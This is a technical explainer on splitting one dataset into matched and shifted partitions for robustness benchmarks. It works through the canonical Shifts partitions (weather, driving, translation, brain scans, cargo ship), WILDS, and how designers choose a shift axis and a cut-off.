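# Splitting one dataset into matched and shifted partitions for robustness benchmarks

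## What matched and shifted partitions are

A machine learning model learns a task from records. A weather model, for instance, learns to predict air temperature from station readings and the temperatures that went with them. A robustness benchmark measures how well a model performs on records unlike those it learned from. Researchers can build one by collecting test data in a new setting, or by dividing an existing dataset so that part of the test data resembles the training data and part differs from it in a known respect, such as date, region or climate. This kind of division is called a partition, and the meaning of the benchmark's scores depends largely on how its designers divided the data.

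### The random split

To test a model, a researcher usually shuffles the records, sets aside perhaps a fifth of them, trains the model on the rest and scores it on the portion set aside. Because the split is random, both portions contain the same seasons, places and instruments in roughly the same proportions. The score therefore estimates how the model will do on further records from the same source. Applying that estimate to real use assumes that training, validation and deployment data are all independent draws from one distribution (the "i.i.d." assumption). *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a collection of weather, translation and driving data, states this assumption and adds that it seldom holds in practice.

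A random split cannot measure how a model performs on records unlike its training data, because it doesn't group those records into a separate test set. The few that land in the test set by chance have little effect on the average score. This limitation became clear in natural language processing (NLP) as scores rose. According to Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, results on GLUE, a suite of language-understanding tasks, rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 in less than a year. Over the same years, many studies found that models with top scores on random splits failed on text from another genre, topic or population. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) review 257 papers in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* and report that random splits can give optimistic estimates and represent deployment poorly. They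 also hold that no single split is right for every purpose.

The effect is easiest to see when researchers divide one corpus both ways. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this with about 45,000 traffic scenes, from which models predict where vehicles will move. With a random split, the average error in the predicted end position was 0.6% higher on the test set than on the development set. When unusual road layouts were held back for the test set, the error was 13% higher.

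### Five sets from one dataset

A benchmark needs separate records for training, development and evaluation. Researchers fit models on the training set and use the development set, which many sources call the validation set, to choose among models and settings. They use the evaluation set, or test set, only for the final reported score. If they also used it to choose, they would favour whatever happened to suit those records, and the score would be too high.

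A robustness benchmark divides both the development set and the evaluation set into a matched split and a shifted split. The matched split, also called in-domain or in-distribution (ID), holds records from the same distribution as the training records. The shifted split, also called out-of-domain or out-of-distribution (OOD), holds records that differ from the training records along a chosen property, the shift axis. This axis usually divides the records into domains, which are groups that share a source, such as one hospital, country, weather station or year.

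One of the ten datasets in the *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a clear example. It has 203,029 photographs from 323 camera traps, the motion-triggered cameras that ecologists leave in the wild. The task is to name the animal species, and each camera is a domain.

| Set | Purpose | Camera-trap example |
|---|---|---|
| Training | fit the model | 129,809 photos, 243 cameras |
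| Matched development | choose models and settings | 7,314 photos, training cameras, other days |
| Shifted development | choose models and settings | 14,961 photos, 32 other cameras |
| Matched evaluation | final score | 8,154 photos, training cameras, other days |
| Shifted evaluation | final score | 42,791 photos, 48 further cameras |

This layout gives two comparable scores for one trained model. A ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, had a macro F1 of 47.0 on the matched evaluation set and 31.0 on the shifted one. Macro F1 runs from 0 to 100 here and gives rare species the same weight as common ones. A random split of the same photographs would have put nearly every camera into the training set, so there would be no shifted score.

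"Matched" is a relative term. In the table, the matched photographs come from the same cameras and places as the training photographs, but from slightly different dates. The benchmark's designer decides which differences count as the shift and which are ordinary variation.

Not every benchmark has all five sets. *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a layout with no shifted development set. A random 90% of the records for 1850–2014 are used for training and the other 10% for the matched test. There are two shifted tests, one covering 2015–2023 and the other using projections to 2100 under two emission scenarios. The researchers also used no data from after 2014 to choose settings, so that the shifted tests would be real extrapolation. A benchmark usually has one fixed division that all users are expected to follow. Malinin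 and colleagues call theirs the canonical partition, and divide their weather data by both time and climate.

### Domains as a mixture

Koh and colleagues describe the shift between training and test data with a mixture. Let P_d be the distribution of records in domain d, say all readings from one climate type. The training and test distributions are then weighted sums over the same list of domains:

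P_train = Σ q_d · P_d

P_test = Σ r_d · P_d

The weights q_d and r_d are domain d's shares of the training and test data, respectively, and each set of weights adds up to one. A split is matched if r_d = q_d for every domain and shifted otherwise. The weights in a shifted split can differ in two ways.

With unseen domains, none of the domains in the test data appear in training. For example, a model might learn from tropical and dry stations and then have to predict temperatures at snowbound ones. Koh and colleagues call this problem domain generalisation, and usually score models by their average performance over the test data. With changed proportions, every test domain also appears in training, but in a different share. Polar stations, for example, might supply a tenth of the training records and half of the test records. Koh and colleagues call this subpopulation shift, and usually score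 models by their performance on the domain where they do worst.

Suppose a model's mean temperature error is 1.5 °C at mild stations and 3 °C at polar ones, and polar stations make up a tenth of the training data. On a matched set, the expected error is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.65 °C. On a test set that is half polar, it rises to 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.25 °C, even though the error in each climate is unchanged. The second figure can be calculated from the per-climate errors on the matched set. But if the training data had no polar records, the matched set would have none either, and only a shifted split could provide the polar error.

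Real partitions often combine the two. In the satellite-image dataset of WILDS, the training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 or later, so the test years are unseen. The same five world regions appear in both sets, and the score is the accuracy in the worst region. A domain that is present but extremely rare in training also falls between the two cases.

### Changes in inputs, in labels and in the relation between them

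The mixture describes where the records come from. It leaves open what is statistically different about them, and for that researchers take the joint distribution of inputs X and labels Y apart. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that estimates what students know, sets out the usual scheme:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

Each kind of shift changes one factor and leaves its partner alone.

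- Covariate shift changes the inputs, P(X), while P(Y | X) stays fixed. The test months bring colder and drier readings, but a given set of readings still points to the same temperature.
- Label shift changes the label frequencies, P(Y), while P(X | Y) stays fixed. Snow accounts for a third of the test records instead of a twentieth, but snowy days look on the instruments as they always did.
- Concept shift, or concept drift, changes the relation P(Y | X) while P(X) stays fixed. Readings that went with rain at the training stations go with snow at the test stations.

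Papers use different names for the same shift, so a reader comparing them has to check the formula. For example, Hupkes and colleagues use "label shift" for a change in P(Y | X), while *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, and most other papers call it concept shift.

It can be hard to tell which of these kinds a real change belongs to. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration, along with seasonal change, under covariate shift. For the sensor changes, this is correct only if the relation between reading and label stays the same. If a new thermometer reads one degree high, the same reading now corresponds to a different air temperature, so P(Y | X) changes as well as P(X).

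Holzinger and Colletti (2026) observe in *Drift Happens* that the kinds of shift rarely occur alone. For example, in the Shifts weather data, a rule that always predicts the most common precipitation class is right on 37.9% of the matched evaluation records and 30.0% of the shifted ones, so the label frequencies differ between the two splits. The inputs surely differ too, since the shifted records come from colder climates and another season.

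Hupkes and colleagues point out that when concept shift gives the same text one label in training and another in the test, it is unclear what a good model should answer. For example, "it doesn't run" is a complaint about software but praise for mascara. They describe fixing this by adding the missing context to the input, which turns the problem into covariate shift. In the rain and snow case, that context might be the station's altitude. Whether a partition contains concept shift therefore depends partly on which features its designers included.

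### Re-splitting and its alternatives

Partitioning one dataset is one way to obtain a shift. In their GenBench taxonomy of generalisation research, Hupkes and colleagues sort the sources of shift by how much the experimenter controls. They treat all the data in an experiment as draws from a base distribution over inputs, labels and a property of interest τ. A rule f(τ) picks the records for each set.

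| Source of shift | Data | Division into training and test |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally occurring | real, from corpora that already differ | comes with the corpora |
| Partitioned natural | real | the experimenter's rule |
| Generated | one side real, the other made for the purpose | follows from how the made side was built |
| Fully generated | synthetic or templated | the experimenter's rule |

Hupkes and colleagues reviewed 619 experiments, of which almost half used naturally occurring shifts and 11% used fully generated data. Re-splitting mostly fits their category of partitioned natural data. However, that category covers splits along properties that nobody would ordinarily use to divide a corpus, such as sentence length, and they count differences in time period or domain as naturally occurring. A weather archive split by date and climate is therefore a borderline case, because the differences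 between the partitions are natural but the designer chooses where to split the data.

The main argument for re-splitting a dataset is that it holds other things roughly constant. Navarro and colleagues point out that it needs no new data collection and keeps the format and quality of the records the same on both sides. In the Shifts weather data, for example, every record has the same 123 meteorological features. The translation task in the same collection instead combines text from different sources. Its training text is mostly news and parliamentary proceedings, its matched evaluation text is news from another source, and its shifted text consists of Reddit posts, which the organisers had to gather, correct and pass to expert translators. The best baseline scored 30.1 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, on the matched text and 21.5 on the shifted text. Slang and bad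 spelling probably explain most of the drop, but the two sets of reference translations also have different origins, and the score does not separate the effects.

Navarro and colleagues go too far in saying that the induced shift is then the only variation, because the records on the shifted side may be harder for any model, however it was trained.

Re-splitting a dataset limits the shift to the range the data covers. The Shifts weather records run from September 2018 to September 2019, so a partition can compare spring with summer or the tropics with the poles, but not one decade with another. For the same reason, the climate benchmark described above relies on simulated scenarios for everything after 2023. The records must also include the property that defines the shift. Navarro and colleagues note that driving datasets of their kind generally lack the time of day and the weather, so neither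 can be used to define a shift. A shifted split can also leave less data for training. *TokaMark* (2026), a benchmark on plasma experiments in a fusion device, offers both a random and a chronological split of the same experiments. For its first task, the random split leaves 8,257 experiments for training and the chronological split leaves 6,127.

### From WILDS to current practice

Researchers studied distribution shift long before they had a common layout for testing it. Koh and colleagues mention datasets from the 1990s and 2000s for tagging words, rating reviews and classifying land cover, most of them small by later standards. Much of the work that followed altered images artificially, by adding noise or swapping backgrounds. WILDS, first released in December 2020, returned to real differences between hospitals, countries, users and years. It adapted existing datasets, reworking the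 splits for most of them, and kept only shifts that clearly lowered scores. The Shifts benchmark followed in 2021 with larger industrial datasets, and it also tested uncertainty estimates. It allows other partitions of its weather and driving data and supplies the tools for making them.

By 2026, some researchers were splitting a dataset at several points instead of one. Holzinger and Colletti divide datasets, including a collection of 37,921 American school portraits from 1905 to 2013, into time slices. For each slice, they train a model on 70% of the records up to that point, use the remaining 30% as matched data, and treat everything later as shifted. The scores form a matrix with one row for each training cut-off and one column for each test period. It shows how performance changes as the gap in time grows.

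Large language models have brought a new difficulty because they are trained on much of the public record before benchmark designers divide it. *AssayBench* (2026), which tests predictions of genetic screen results, assigns screens published before 2021 to training, those from 2021 to development, and later ones to the test. A language model may have been trained on the papers behind all three sets, so the researchers supplemented the re-split data with a small new collection of 19 screens published after September 2025.

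## The canonical partitions of the Shifts datasets

In 2021, Malinin and colleagues presented the Shifts benchmark, with its weather, translation and driving datasets, at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that also hosted a competition on the data. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) added brain scans and readings from a cargo ship. The canonical partition of each dataset has all five sets. The designers also wanted the two shifted sets to differ from each other.

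### Weather

The weather data come from Yandex, a Russian technology company that uses them in its forecasts. They contain about 10 million records from some 8,000 weather stations, covering 1 September 2018 to 1 September 2019. Most of the 123 features are outputs of three physical forecasting models. The two targets for each record are the air temperature two metres above the ground and one of nine classes of cloud and precipitation.

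To divide the records by climate, Malinin and colleagues used the version for 2010 of the Köppen classification, a standard map of the world's climates. They gave each record the label of the nearest point on the map's half-degree grid. The map has five main types: Tropical, Dry, Mild Temperate, Snow and Polar. The label depends only on location, so a station keeps it all year, and a Snow record from July is a summer reading from a place with cold winters.

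They then cut the year at three dates:

| Period | Tropical, Dry, Mild Temperate | Snow | Polar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September to 8 April | training and both matched sets | unused | unused |
| 8 April to 14 May | unused | unused | unused |
| 14 May to 8 July | unused | shifted evaluation | shifted evaluation |
| 8 July to 1 September | unused | shifted development (a sample) | unused |

The resulting sets have these sizes:

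| Set | Tropical | Dry | Mild Temperate | Snow | Polar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 416,310 | 690,284 | 2,022,998 | 0 | 0 | 3,129,592 |
| Matched development | 6,641 | 10,961 | 32,398 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Shifted development | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 |
| Matched evaluation | 74,406 | 123,487 | 363,212 | 0 | 0 | 561,105 |
| Shifted evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 525,967 | 50,659 | 576,626 |

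The training set and the two matched sets have nearly the same mix of climates. Mild Temperate stations, for example, supply 64.6% of the training records, 64.8% of the matched development records and 64.7% of the matched evaluation records. Malinin and colleagues also added two artificial rows to the training set so that each of the nine precipitation classes would have at least one training example. They filled in the features of these rows with averages over the whole training set. Presumably two classes had no real examples in those months and climates, in which case a model could learn almost nothing about them.

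The five sets add up to 4,367,323 records, so about 5.6 million of the 10 million, or 56%, go unused. Because the records are evenly distributed over the year, we can roughly estimate where the unused ones lie. The three training climates produced about 17,000 records a day up to 8 April, so the remaining 146 days should contain about 2.5 million unused records. Snow stations account for roughly another 2.9 million, mostly from before 14 May, and Polar stations for about 0.3 million.

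Most of these unused records differ from the training data in only one respect. A reading from a tropical station in June is from a new season but a familiar climate, and a reading from a Snow station in January is the reverse. Every shifted record in the canonical partition differs in both season and climate, so readers cannot tell from the scores alone which of the two caused a model's errors.

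Malinin and colleagues used some of the leftover records to separate the shift in time from the shift in climate. They trained one set of models with added records from other climates in the training months, so that only the shift in time remained. For another set, they added records from other months in the training climates, so that only the shift in climate remained. Adding months improved temperature predictions more than adding climates did. Users can make similar partitions with the tools that come with the data.

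The final shifted test data comes from earlier in the year than the shifted development data because Malinin and colleagues chose the two periods by their distance from the training data in the calendar year. The training months begin in September, so late August is seasonally close to them. The development records, from July and August, are at most 55 days from the nearest training date. The point furthest from any training date is about 20 June, in the middle of the evaluation period. This ordering suits a test of unfamiliar seasons, but it is less suited to simulating deployment, where a team would choose its model first and then apply it to later data.

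The target temperatures in both shifted sets are warmer on average than those in the matched ones, even though Snow and Polar are the coldest of the five climates. Malinin and colleagues suggest that this is because the shifted records come from the northern summer, while most of the matched ones come from the northern winter.

### The reasons for the design

Malinin and colleagues wanted shifts that occur in practice and are large enough to make full robustness hard to reach. They wanted this partly because Shifts also tests uncertainty estimates, the numbers a model gives to indicate how likely its predictions are to be wrong. They argue that no team can collect enough data to cover every situation, so a model needs to signal when its predictions may be unreliable. A benchmark on which models made few errors would provide little evidence of whether they can do this.

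The difference between the shifted development set and the shifted evaluation set mattered for the competition because entrants had three months to adapt their models to the development data. According to the timetable in Yandex Research's *Shifts Challenge*, they received the training and development data, with targets and metadata, on 20 July 2021. They received the evaluation data, without targets or metadata, on 17 October and had until 7 November to submit. If both shifted sets had contained the same shift, a high score could have come from tuning to that one shift.

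In the weather data, this difference is smaller than the list of climates suggests, because Polar stations, which are new in the evaluation set, supply only 9% of its shifted records. The other 91% come from Snow stations, which entrants had already seen in the development data, though in different weeks.

The labels that define the shift, such as climate type, are for analysing results. Malinin and colleagues did not give the climate label to their models as a feature. They assume that a model's builders don't know which other domains exist or whether a given record is shifted, because in real use they usually wouldn't. They describe this setup as stricter than WILDS, where methods may use domain labels. It rules out methods such as invariant risk minimisation, which looks for patterns that hold across labelled training domains. Withholding the label does not hide the climate completely,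 because the 123 features include the sun's height and the usual temperature at the location, from which a model could infer much of the same information.

The benchmark's main scores pool the matched and shifted records because a user who cannot tell which records are shifted needs a model whose uncertainty is useful on all of them. *Introducing the Shifts Challenge*, by OATML, the Oxford research group that co-organised the competition, gives two examples from driving. A model trained in Moscow may do badly on a rare Moscow scene with extremely dense traffic, even though the scene counts as matched. It may also do well on a Tel Aviv street that resembles Moscow, even though that scene counts as shifted. High uncertainty would be right for the Moscow scene and wrong for the Tel Aviv one, so OATML rejects the common practice of grading uncertainty by how well it separates matched records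 from shifted ones.

### Driving

The canonical partitions of the other four datasets have these sizes:

| Dataset | Shift axis | Training | Matched dev. | Shifted dev. | Matched eval. | Shifted eval. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving (scenes) | city and precipitation | 388,406 | 27,036 | 9,569 | 26,865 | 9,939 |
| Translation (sentence pairs) | style of language | 62 million | 1,997 | 1,362 | 3,000 | 3,063 |
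| Brain scans | hospital | 33 | 7 | 25 | 33 | 74 |
| Cargo ship (records) | wind speed and time | 530,706 | 18,368 | 18,368 | 47,227 | 47,227 |

The driving data is the closest to the weather data in design. It has 600,000 scenes that Yandex's self-driving cars recorded in six places. Each scene lasts ten seconds, and a model must predict from the first five where the surrounding vehicles will go in the next five. Malinin and colleagues note that companies usually concentrate their test fleets in a few locations because adding new locations is expensive, and then face a distribution shift when they expand. The partition imitates this by taking training data from one city and test data from others.

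The 600,000 scenes are divided into portions of 500,000 for training, 50,000 for development and 50,000 for evaluation, and each portion includes all six places. Each set in the canonical partition is a subset of the corresponding portion. The training set contains every Moscow scene without precipitation, and the matched development and evaluation sets contain the same kind of scene. The shifted development set comes from Skolkovo and Innopolis in Russia and Modiin in Israel. The shifted evaluation set comes from Tel Aviv and from Ann Arbor in the United States.

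The selection leaves out 138,185 scenes, or 23% of the total. About half of them are Moscow scenes with rain, sleet or snow. A separate test set of these scenes could have measured the effect of weather in a familiar city. Instead, precipitation appears only in unfamiliar cities, combined with the change of location. Sleet appears only in the shifted evaluation set. The two shifted sets differ less in geography, since each includes an Israeli city.

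Yandex Research also lists season and time of day among the shifts in this task. Each scene has labels for both, but the canonical partition uses only location and precipitation. The Moscow scenes aren't a fair sample of ordinary traffic. When Yandex drew the 600,000 scenes from a larger collection, it favoured scenes on which its own prediction system had made mistakes and places where its cars drove less often. A matched score therefore measures performance on unusually difficult Moscow scenes.

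### Translation

For translation from English to Russian, each of the five sets comes from its own corpus. The training text is a large public collection from WMT, an annual workshop on machine translation. The matched development set is a news test set from WMT 2019. For the matched evaluation set, Yandex staff paired up 30,000 sentences from Global Voices, a news site that publishes in many languages, and drew 3,000 of them at random.

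Both shifted sets are Reddit comments. The development set comes from a robustness challenge at the 2019 workshop. For the evaluation set, the organisers collected 100,000 new comments with the same crawling tool, drew 3,500 sentences from them and removed the unusable ones. Translators then marked every sentence in both sets for seven kinds of irregularity, such as slang, emojis or missing punctuation. These labels, like the climate types, are for analysis.

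The translation partition departs from the plan in two ways. Its matched sets come from different sources than the training text, so "matched" here means similar in style, which is a looser standard than a random draw from the same records. Both shifted sets come from Reddit, so an entrant who adapted a model to the first would find similar language in the second. Anyone who wanted to use the translation data to study a different shift would mostly have to find new text.

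### Brain scans

*Shifts 2.0* includes brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. A model has to mark the lesions in each three-dimensional image, point by point. Malinin and colleagues combined three existing collections with unpublished scans from the University of Lausanne and processed them all the same way. The hospitals differ in their scanners, image resolution and the number of experts who marked the lesions, so each hospital is a domain.

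The scans in the training and matched sets come from Rennes, Bordeaux and Lyon in France and Best in the Netherlands. Scans from Ljubljana in Slovenia form the shifted development set, and scans from Lausanne in Switzerland form the shifted evaluation set. Some patients had several scans, so Malinin and colleagues kept each patient's scans in a single set, because testing a model on patients it had trained on would unfairly inflate its score.

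To choose which hospital to hold back, they first trained models on each hospital alone and tested them on the others. They considered these results unreliable because single hospitals have few scans. They then left out one hospital at a time, training on the rest and testing on the one left out. The scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and the true lesions, adjusted for the amount of lesion in each brain. A perfect score is 100. Each result is for an ensemble of five networks whose predictions they averaged.

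| Excluded hospital | Score on matched test scans | Score on the excluded hospital | Score on Lausanne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rennes | 68.0 | 72.5 | 66.5 |
| Bordeaux | 66.3 | 72.7 | 63.3 |
| Lyon | 65.2 | 70.7 | 64.5 |
| Ljubljana | 68.9 | 50.9 | 57.5 |
| Best | 66.7 | 58.4 | 61.9 |

Malinin and colleagues chose Ljubljana because it had by far the largest drop, 18 points. This makes the shift clear but untypical. On average over the five hospitals, the score on the excluded hospital was only 2 points below the matched score, and each French hospital's score when excluded was higher than the matched score. The French results are probably too favourable as a guide to new hospitals, because the other two French hospitals, whose scans belong to the same collection, were still in the training data. Even so, the Ljubljana result overstates how much scores usually fall at a new hospital.

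Holding back Ljubljana also made the Lausanne test harder. Models trained without Ljubljana scored 57.5 on Lausanne, while the others scored between 61.9 and 66.5. This may be because both hospitals used the same model of scanner, a Siemens Magnetom Trio, and none of the four training hospitals did. The two shifted sets still differ widely in lesion volume, which averages 17.1 millilitres per patient in Ljubljana and 3.3 in Lausanne, compared with 8.6 in the training set.

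The Lausanne scans also stay private. Patients there may withdraw their data at any time, and the researchers can only honour a withdrawal if they control every copy. Other teams therefore submit their models as software packages to a public leaderboard, which runs them on the private scans. The matched evaluation scans and the Ljubljana scans are available for download.

### The cargo ship

The last dataset comes from a single merchant ship, whose sensors recorded its state every minute. The task is to predict the power of the main engine from the ship's speed, its depth in the water and the weather. Malinin and colleagues split the records by wind speed and time. They use wind speed as a proxy for the state of the sea, which the available data cover only partly. Time is a proxy for gradual changes, mainly sensor drift and the growth of marine life on the hull, which makes the ship need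 more power at the same speed. They considered other axes but decided that these would add complexity without practical benefit.

| Sets | Period | Wind speed |
|---|---|---|
| Training and both matched sets | first 39.4 months after a hull cleaning | below 19 knots |
| Shifted development | next 6.6 months | 19 to 26 knots |
| Shifted evaluation | last 18 months | 19 to 40 knots |

These periods add up to 64 months, although Malinin and colleagues elsewhere describe the data as covering four years. The ship's hull was not cleaned again during the period, so growth could build up on it throughout. Unlike in the weather data, the shifted evaluation set is the latest in time. It also includes the strongest winds, so time and wind speed again change together. The partition includes no strong winds from the early months and no light winds from the later ones, so a high error on the shifted sets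 could come from rough seas, the state of the hull or both.

The inputs capture more of the shift here than in the other tasks, because they include the wind and the time since the last hull cleaning, but they still omit some factors that change with these. To study the effect of the missing factors, Malinin and colleagues made a second version of the dataset with the same partition, in which a physics simulation calculates the engine power from the recorded conditions and adds random noise, so the inputs contain all the relevant causes. They also used the simulation to produce 2.5 million further records in which every condition varies independently, including combinations a real crew would avoid, such as high speed in a severe storm.

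Malinin and colleagues also kept the ship's evaluation sets private, in this case to prevent even accidental leakage, and planned to release them only if the public leaderboard closed.

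## Choosing the shift axis and where to cut it

Every partition in the Shifts collection depends on two choices: a property that separates familiar records from unfamiliar ones, such as wind speed, and a cut-off, such as 19 knots. Navarro and colleagues write these choices as two functions. The characterisation function c turns a record s into a description, which can be a number, a category or a long list of numbers. The splitting function f compares that description with those of the other records and assigns the record to one side:

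f(c(s)) = seen or unseen

Researchers train and tune models on the seen records and test them on the unseen ones. In the Shifts weather data, c returns a record's date and climate type, and f applies the cut-off dates and the list of climates.

A designer can change either function without changing the other. For example, they can keep wind speed as the property and raise the cut-off to 25 knots, or keep the rule "hold out the top 15%" and apply it to another property. According to Navarro and colleagues, earlier traffic prediction benchmarks each divided scenes on a single basis, so nobody could compare results across them.

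### Three ways to split the same driving scenes

Navarro and colleagues apply the scheme to 45,000 scenes from a public dataset by the self-driving company Waymo. Each version uses 70% of the scenes for training, 15% for development and 15% for testing.

- In BackgroundAgents, c counts the road users that human annotators judged irrelevant to the self-driving car's behaviour. The test set takes the 15% of scenes with the most of them, and the researchers then delete these road users from the test scenes. A good model's predictions for the car should not change.
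- In EgoSafeShift, c scores how much the surrounding traffic matters for the car's safety. The test set takes the scenes above the 85th percentile.
- In Environments, c converts the road map of each scene into a network of points and links, and then into a numerical summary of the network's shape. The function f groups these summaries into ten clusters and holds out the most compact and clearly separated ones. They turn out to be simple roads, mostly long parallel lanes with few crossings.

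A fourth version, the control, divides the scenes uniformly at random, with the same set sizes and models. The table compares the four versions by BrierFDE, an error measure where lower is better. Each model proposes six paths for a vehicle, and BrierFDE is the distance in metres between the true end point and the closest proposed one, plus a penalty if the model gave that path a low probability.

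| Split | Change in error from development to test, average of five models | Same change for the simplest model |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform control | +0.41% | +1.15% |
| BackgroundAgents | +19.59% | +11.44% |
| EgoSafeShift | +9.26% | +2.88% |
| Environments | +11.28% | −4.22% |

In the control, no model's error changed by more than 1.15%. The much larger changes in the other rows therefore come from how the researchers chose and altered the test scenes, rather than from ordinary differences between two random samples. The researchers trained each model only once per split, so small differences between models mean little.

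The control does not show why the errors rose, but the simplest model's results give some indication. This model uses only the car's own past path, not the map or other vehicles, so deleting background traffic can't affect its input. Its error in BackgroundAgents still rose by 11.44%, so the selected scenes must be harder for it. The other four models do use the surrounding traffic, and their errors rose by about 22%. It is unclear how much of that rise comes from the deletion, because the test set combines it with the selection of crowded scenes. Two more test sets would separate the effects: crowded scenes with all their traffic, and ordinary scenes without the background traffic.

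Environments shows the opposite pattern. The simplest model did slightly better on the held-out roads, as expected if those roads are mostly straight, but the other four did 7% to 29% worse. They probably did worse because they had learned to rely on features of complicated junctions, not because the scenes were harder.

A split on one property can also change others. Navarro and colleagues measured how many test scenes each pair of benchmarks shares, as a fraction of all scenes in either test set. They found 8% or 9% for most pairs and took this as evidence that the benchmarks test different conditions. Two random test sets, each containing 15% of the scenes, would share about 8% by the same measure (0.15² / (0.30 − 0.15²)), so these pairs are roughly unrelated. BackgroundAgents and EgoSafeShift share only 1%, so about 2% of the BackgroundAgents test scenes are among the most safety-relevant,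 instead of the 15% expected by chance. The BackgroundAgents test set therefore has more irrelevant traffic than the training set and also fewer dangerous situations. Designers can find such side effects by comparing the two sides on properties they did not split on. Navarro and colleagues did this for the number of relevant road users, which was similar on both sides.

The ranking of the splits also depends on the metric. EgoSafeShift had the smallest increase in BrierFDE, but the rate at which predicted paths came within 25 centimetres of another vehicle rose by 26%. This rate fell in the other two benchmarks.

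Holding out 15% is a convention. A smaller share would leave only extreme scenes in the test set, probably with larger errors but more noise. A larger share would add scenes that barely differ from the training data, because a scene at the 86th percentile is much like one at the 84th. The cutoff also depends on the dataset. The top 15% of scenes from quiet suburbs might be ordinary traffic in a city centre, so two benchmarks with the same rule can test very different levels of danger.

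### Elapsed time and season

Most datasets record dates, which makes time an easy axis to use. Designers still have to decide how to measure distance in time. One measure is elapsed time, the number of days since the training period ended. Another is seasonal distance, the number of calendar days to the nearest date in the training months, counting in either direction and ignoring the year. In the Shifts weather data, the two measures put the shifted sets in opposite orders:

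| | Shifted evaluation set | Shifted development set |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 14 May to 8 July | 8 July to 1 September |
| Days since training ended | 36 to 91 (average 64) | 91 to 146 (average 119) |
| Calendar days to the nearest training date | 36 to 73 (average 58) | 0 to 55 (average 28) |

The development data is further from the training data in elapsed time, but Malinin and colleagues measured distance by time of year, which makes the evaluation data further away.

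Which measure is more useful depends on what causes the errors. Some changes build up over time, as sensors age, operators add or close stations, and the forecasting models that supply most of the input features are updated. Elapsed time is the natural measure for these. Other conditions, such as the height of the sun and the extent of snow cover, follow a yearly cycle, so time of year is a better measure for them.

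The scores fit the seasonal order. For temperature, the table below gives the root mean squared error, which weights large errors heavily. For precipitation, it gives the accuracy. Both are averages for single models.

| Set | Temperature error (°C) | Precipitation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched evaluation | 1.60 | 66.7% |
| Shifted development | 2.30 | 47.5% |
| Shifted evaluation | 2.60 | 44.5% |

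This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Polar stations supply 9% of the evaluation records and none of the development records. If the Snow stations had the same error in both periods, the Polar stations would need an error of about 4.7 °C to raise the total to 2.60. An error that large is possible, but it is twice the error at Snow stations, so season probably explains part of the difference.

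A single year of data can't fully separate gradual change from seasonal change. To test for gradual change alone, a designer would compare the same months in different years, but the Shifts weather data covers exactly one year. To test for season alone, a designer could train on two successive winters and test on the summer between them, which would also need a longer record. The calendar is also only a proxy for season, because stations in the southern hemisphere have summer during the training months and winter in June.

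Other datasets cover enough years for the seasons to matter less. In FMoW-WILDS, a satellite-image dataset in WILDS, Koh and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 59.7% on new images from the training years to 53.0% on images from 2016 onwards, and to 48.1% on images from 2017, the last year. A cut-off date can coincide with some other event. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, so Koh and colleagues checked for a sudden fall in accuracy at that point, but found a gradual decline.

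A gap of several years between training and test data doesn't always hurt performance much. Koh and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from Amazon reviews written up to 2013 and tested it on reviews from 2014 to 2018. It did at most 1.1 percentage points worse than a model trained on reviews from those later years. Presumably the way people praise or criticise products changes more slowly than what satellites photograph.

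### Random or chosen regions, few or many

Regions, hospitals and cameras have no natural order, so the designer has to decide which to hold out. One option is to choose at random, as Koh and colleagues do with software repositories in a code-completion dataset. Because the held-out repositories come from the same pool as the others, they should be about equally difficult, so a lower score on them is probably due to their being new to the model. The average score over many held-out repositories estimates performance on a new one.

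Another option is to choose held-out domains because they differ from the rest. In GlobalWheat-WILDS, where a model finds wheat heads in photographs of fields, the training images come from Europe and the shifted test images from North America and Australia. This split suits a user who wants to train a model on European fields and use it overseas. But the overseas fields may be harder for any model, for example because farmers plant the wheat more densely, so the drop in score may reflect difficulty as well as unfamiliarity. The result also applies only to these continents, not to an average new region.

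Deliberately choosing which group to hold out can produce a much larger drop than a typical choice. Koh and colleagues found this with ENCODE, a genomics dataset for predicting where a protein binds to DNA in different cell types. The original competition tested models on liver cells, the only sample taken directly from human tissue instead of from cells grown in a laboratory. For a protein called MAX, the average precision, a score out of 100, was 68.3 on familiar cell types and 45.0 on liver. The researchers then held out each cell type in turn. The scores averaged 64.9 and 59.6, so the drop shrank from 23 points to 5. Holding out the Ljubljana hospital in the Shifts brain scans had a similar effect to holding out liver.

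Rotation is a good remedy when there are few domains, but it requires training a new model for each one and conflicts with having a single canonical partition. A designer with few domains who wants a fixed partition can at least publish the rotated scores once, so that users know whether the held-out domain is typical.

In the wheat data, a score can depend heavily on which domain is held out. The test images come from 21 sessions, each a set of photographs from one place, time and camera. One model's accuracy ranged from 16% to 77% across sessions, with a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the sessions were independent, the average over all 21 would have a standard error of 17 / √21, or about 4 points, compared with 17 for a single session. The true uncertainty is larger, because the 21 sessions come from only five research sites and sessions from the same site tend to have similar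 scores. For instance, both sessions from one American site scored below 20%. The number of sites therefore affects the precision of the average more than the number of sessions does, and much more than the number of photographs.

Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset for finding tumours in tissue images, has hundreds of thousands of images from only five hospitals, and one hospital supplies the whole shifted test set. Koh and colleagues warn developers about datasets like this because a method could do well just by happening to suit that hospital.

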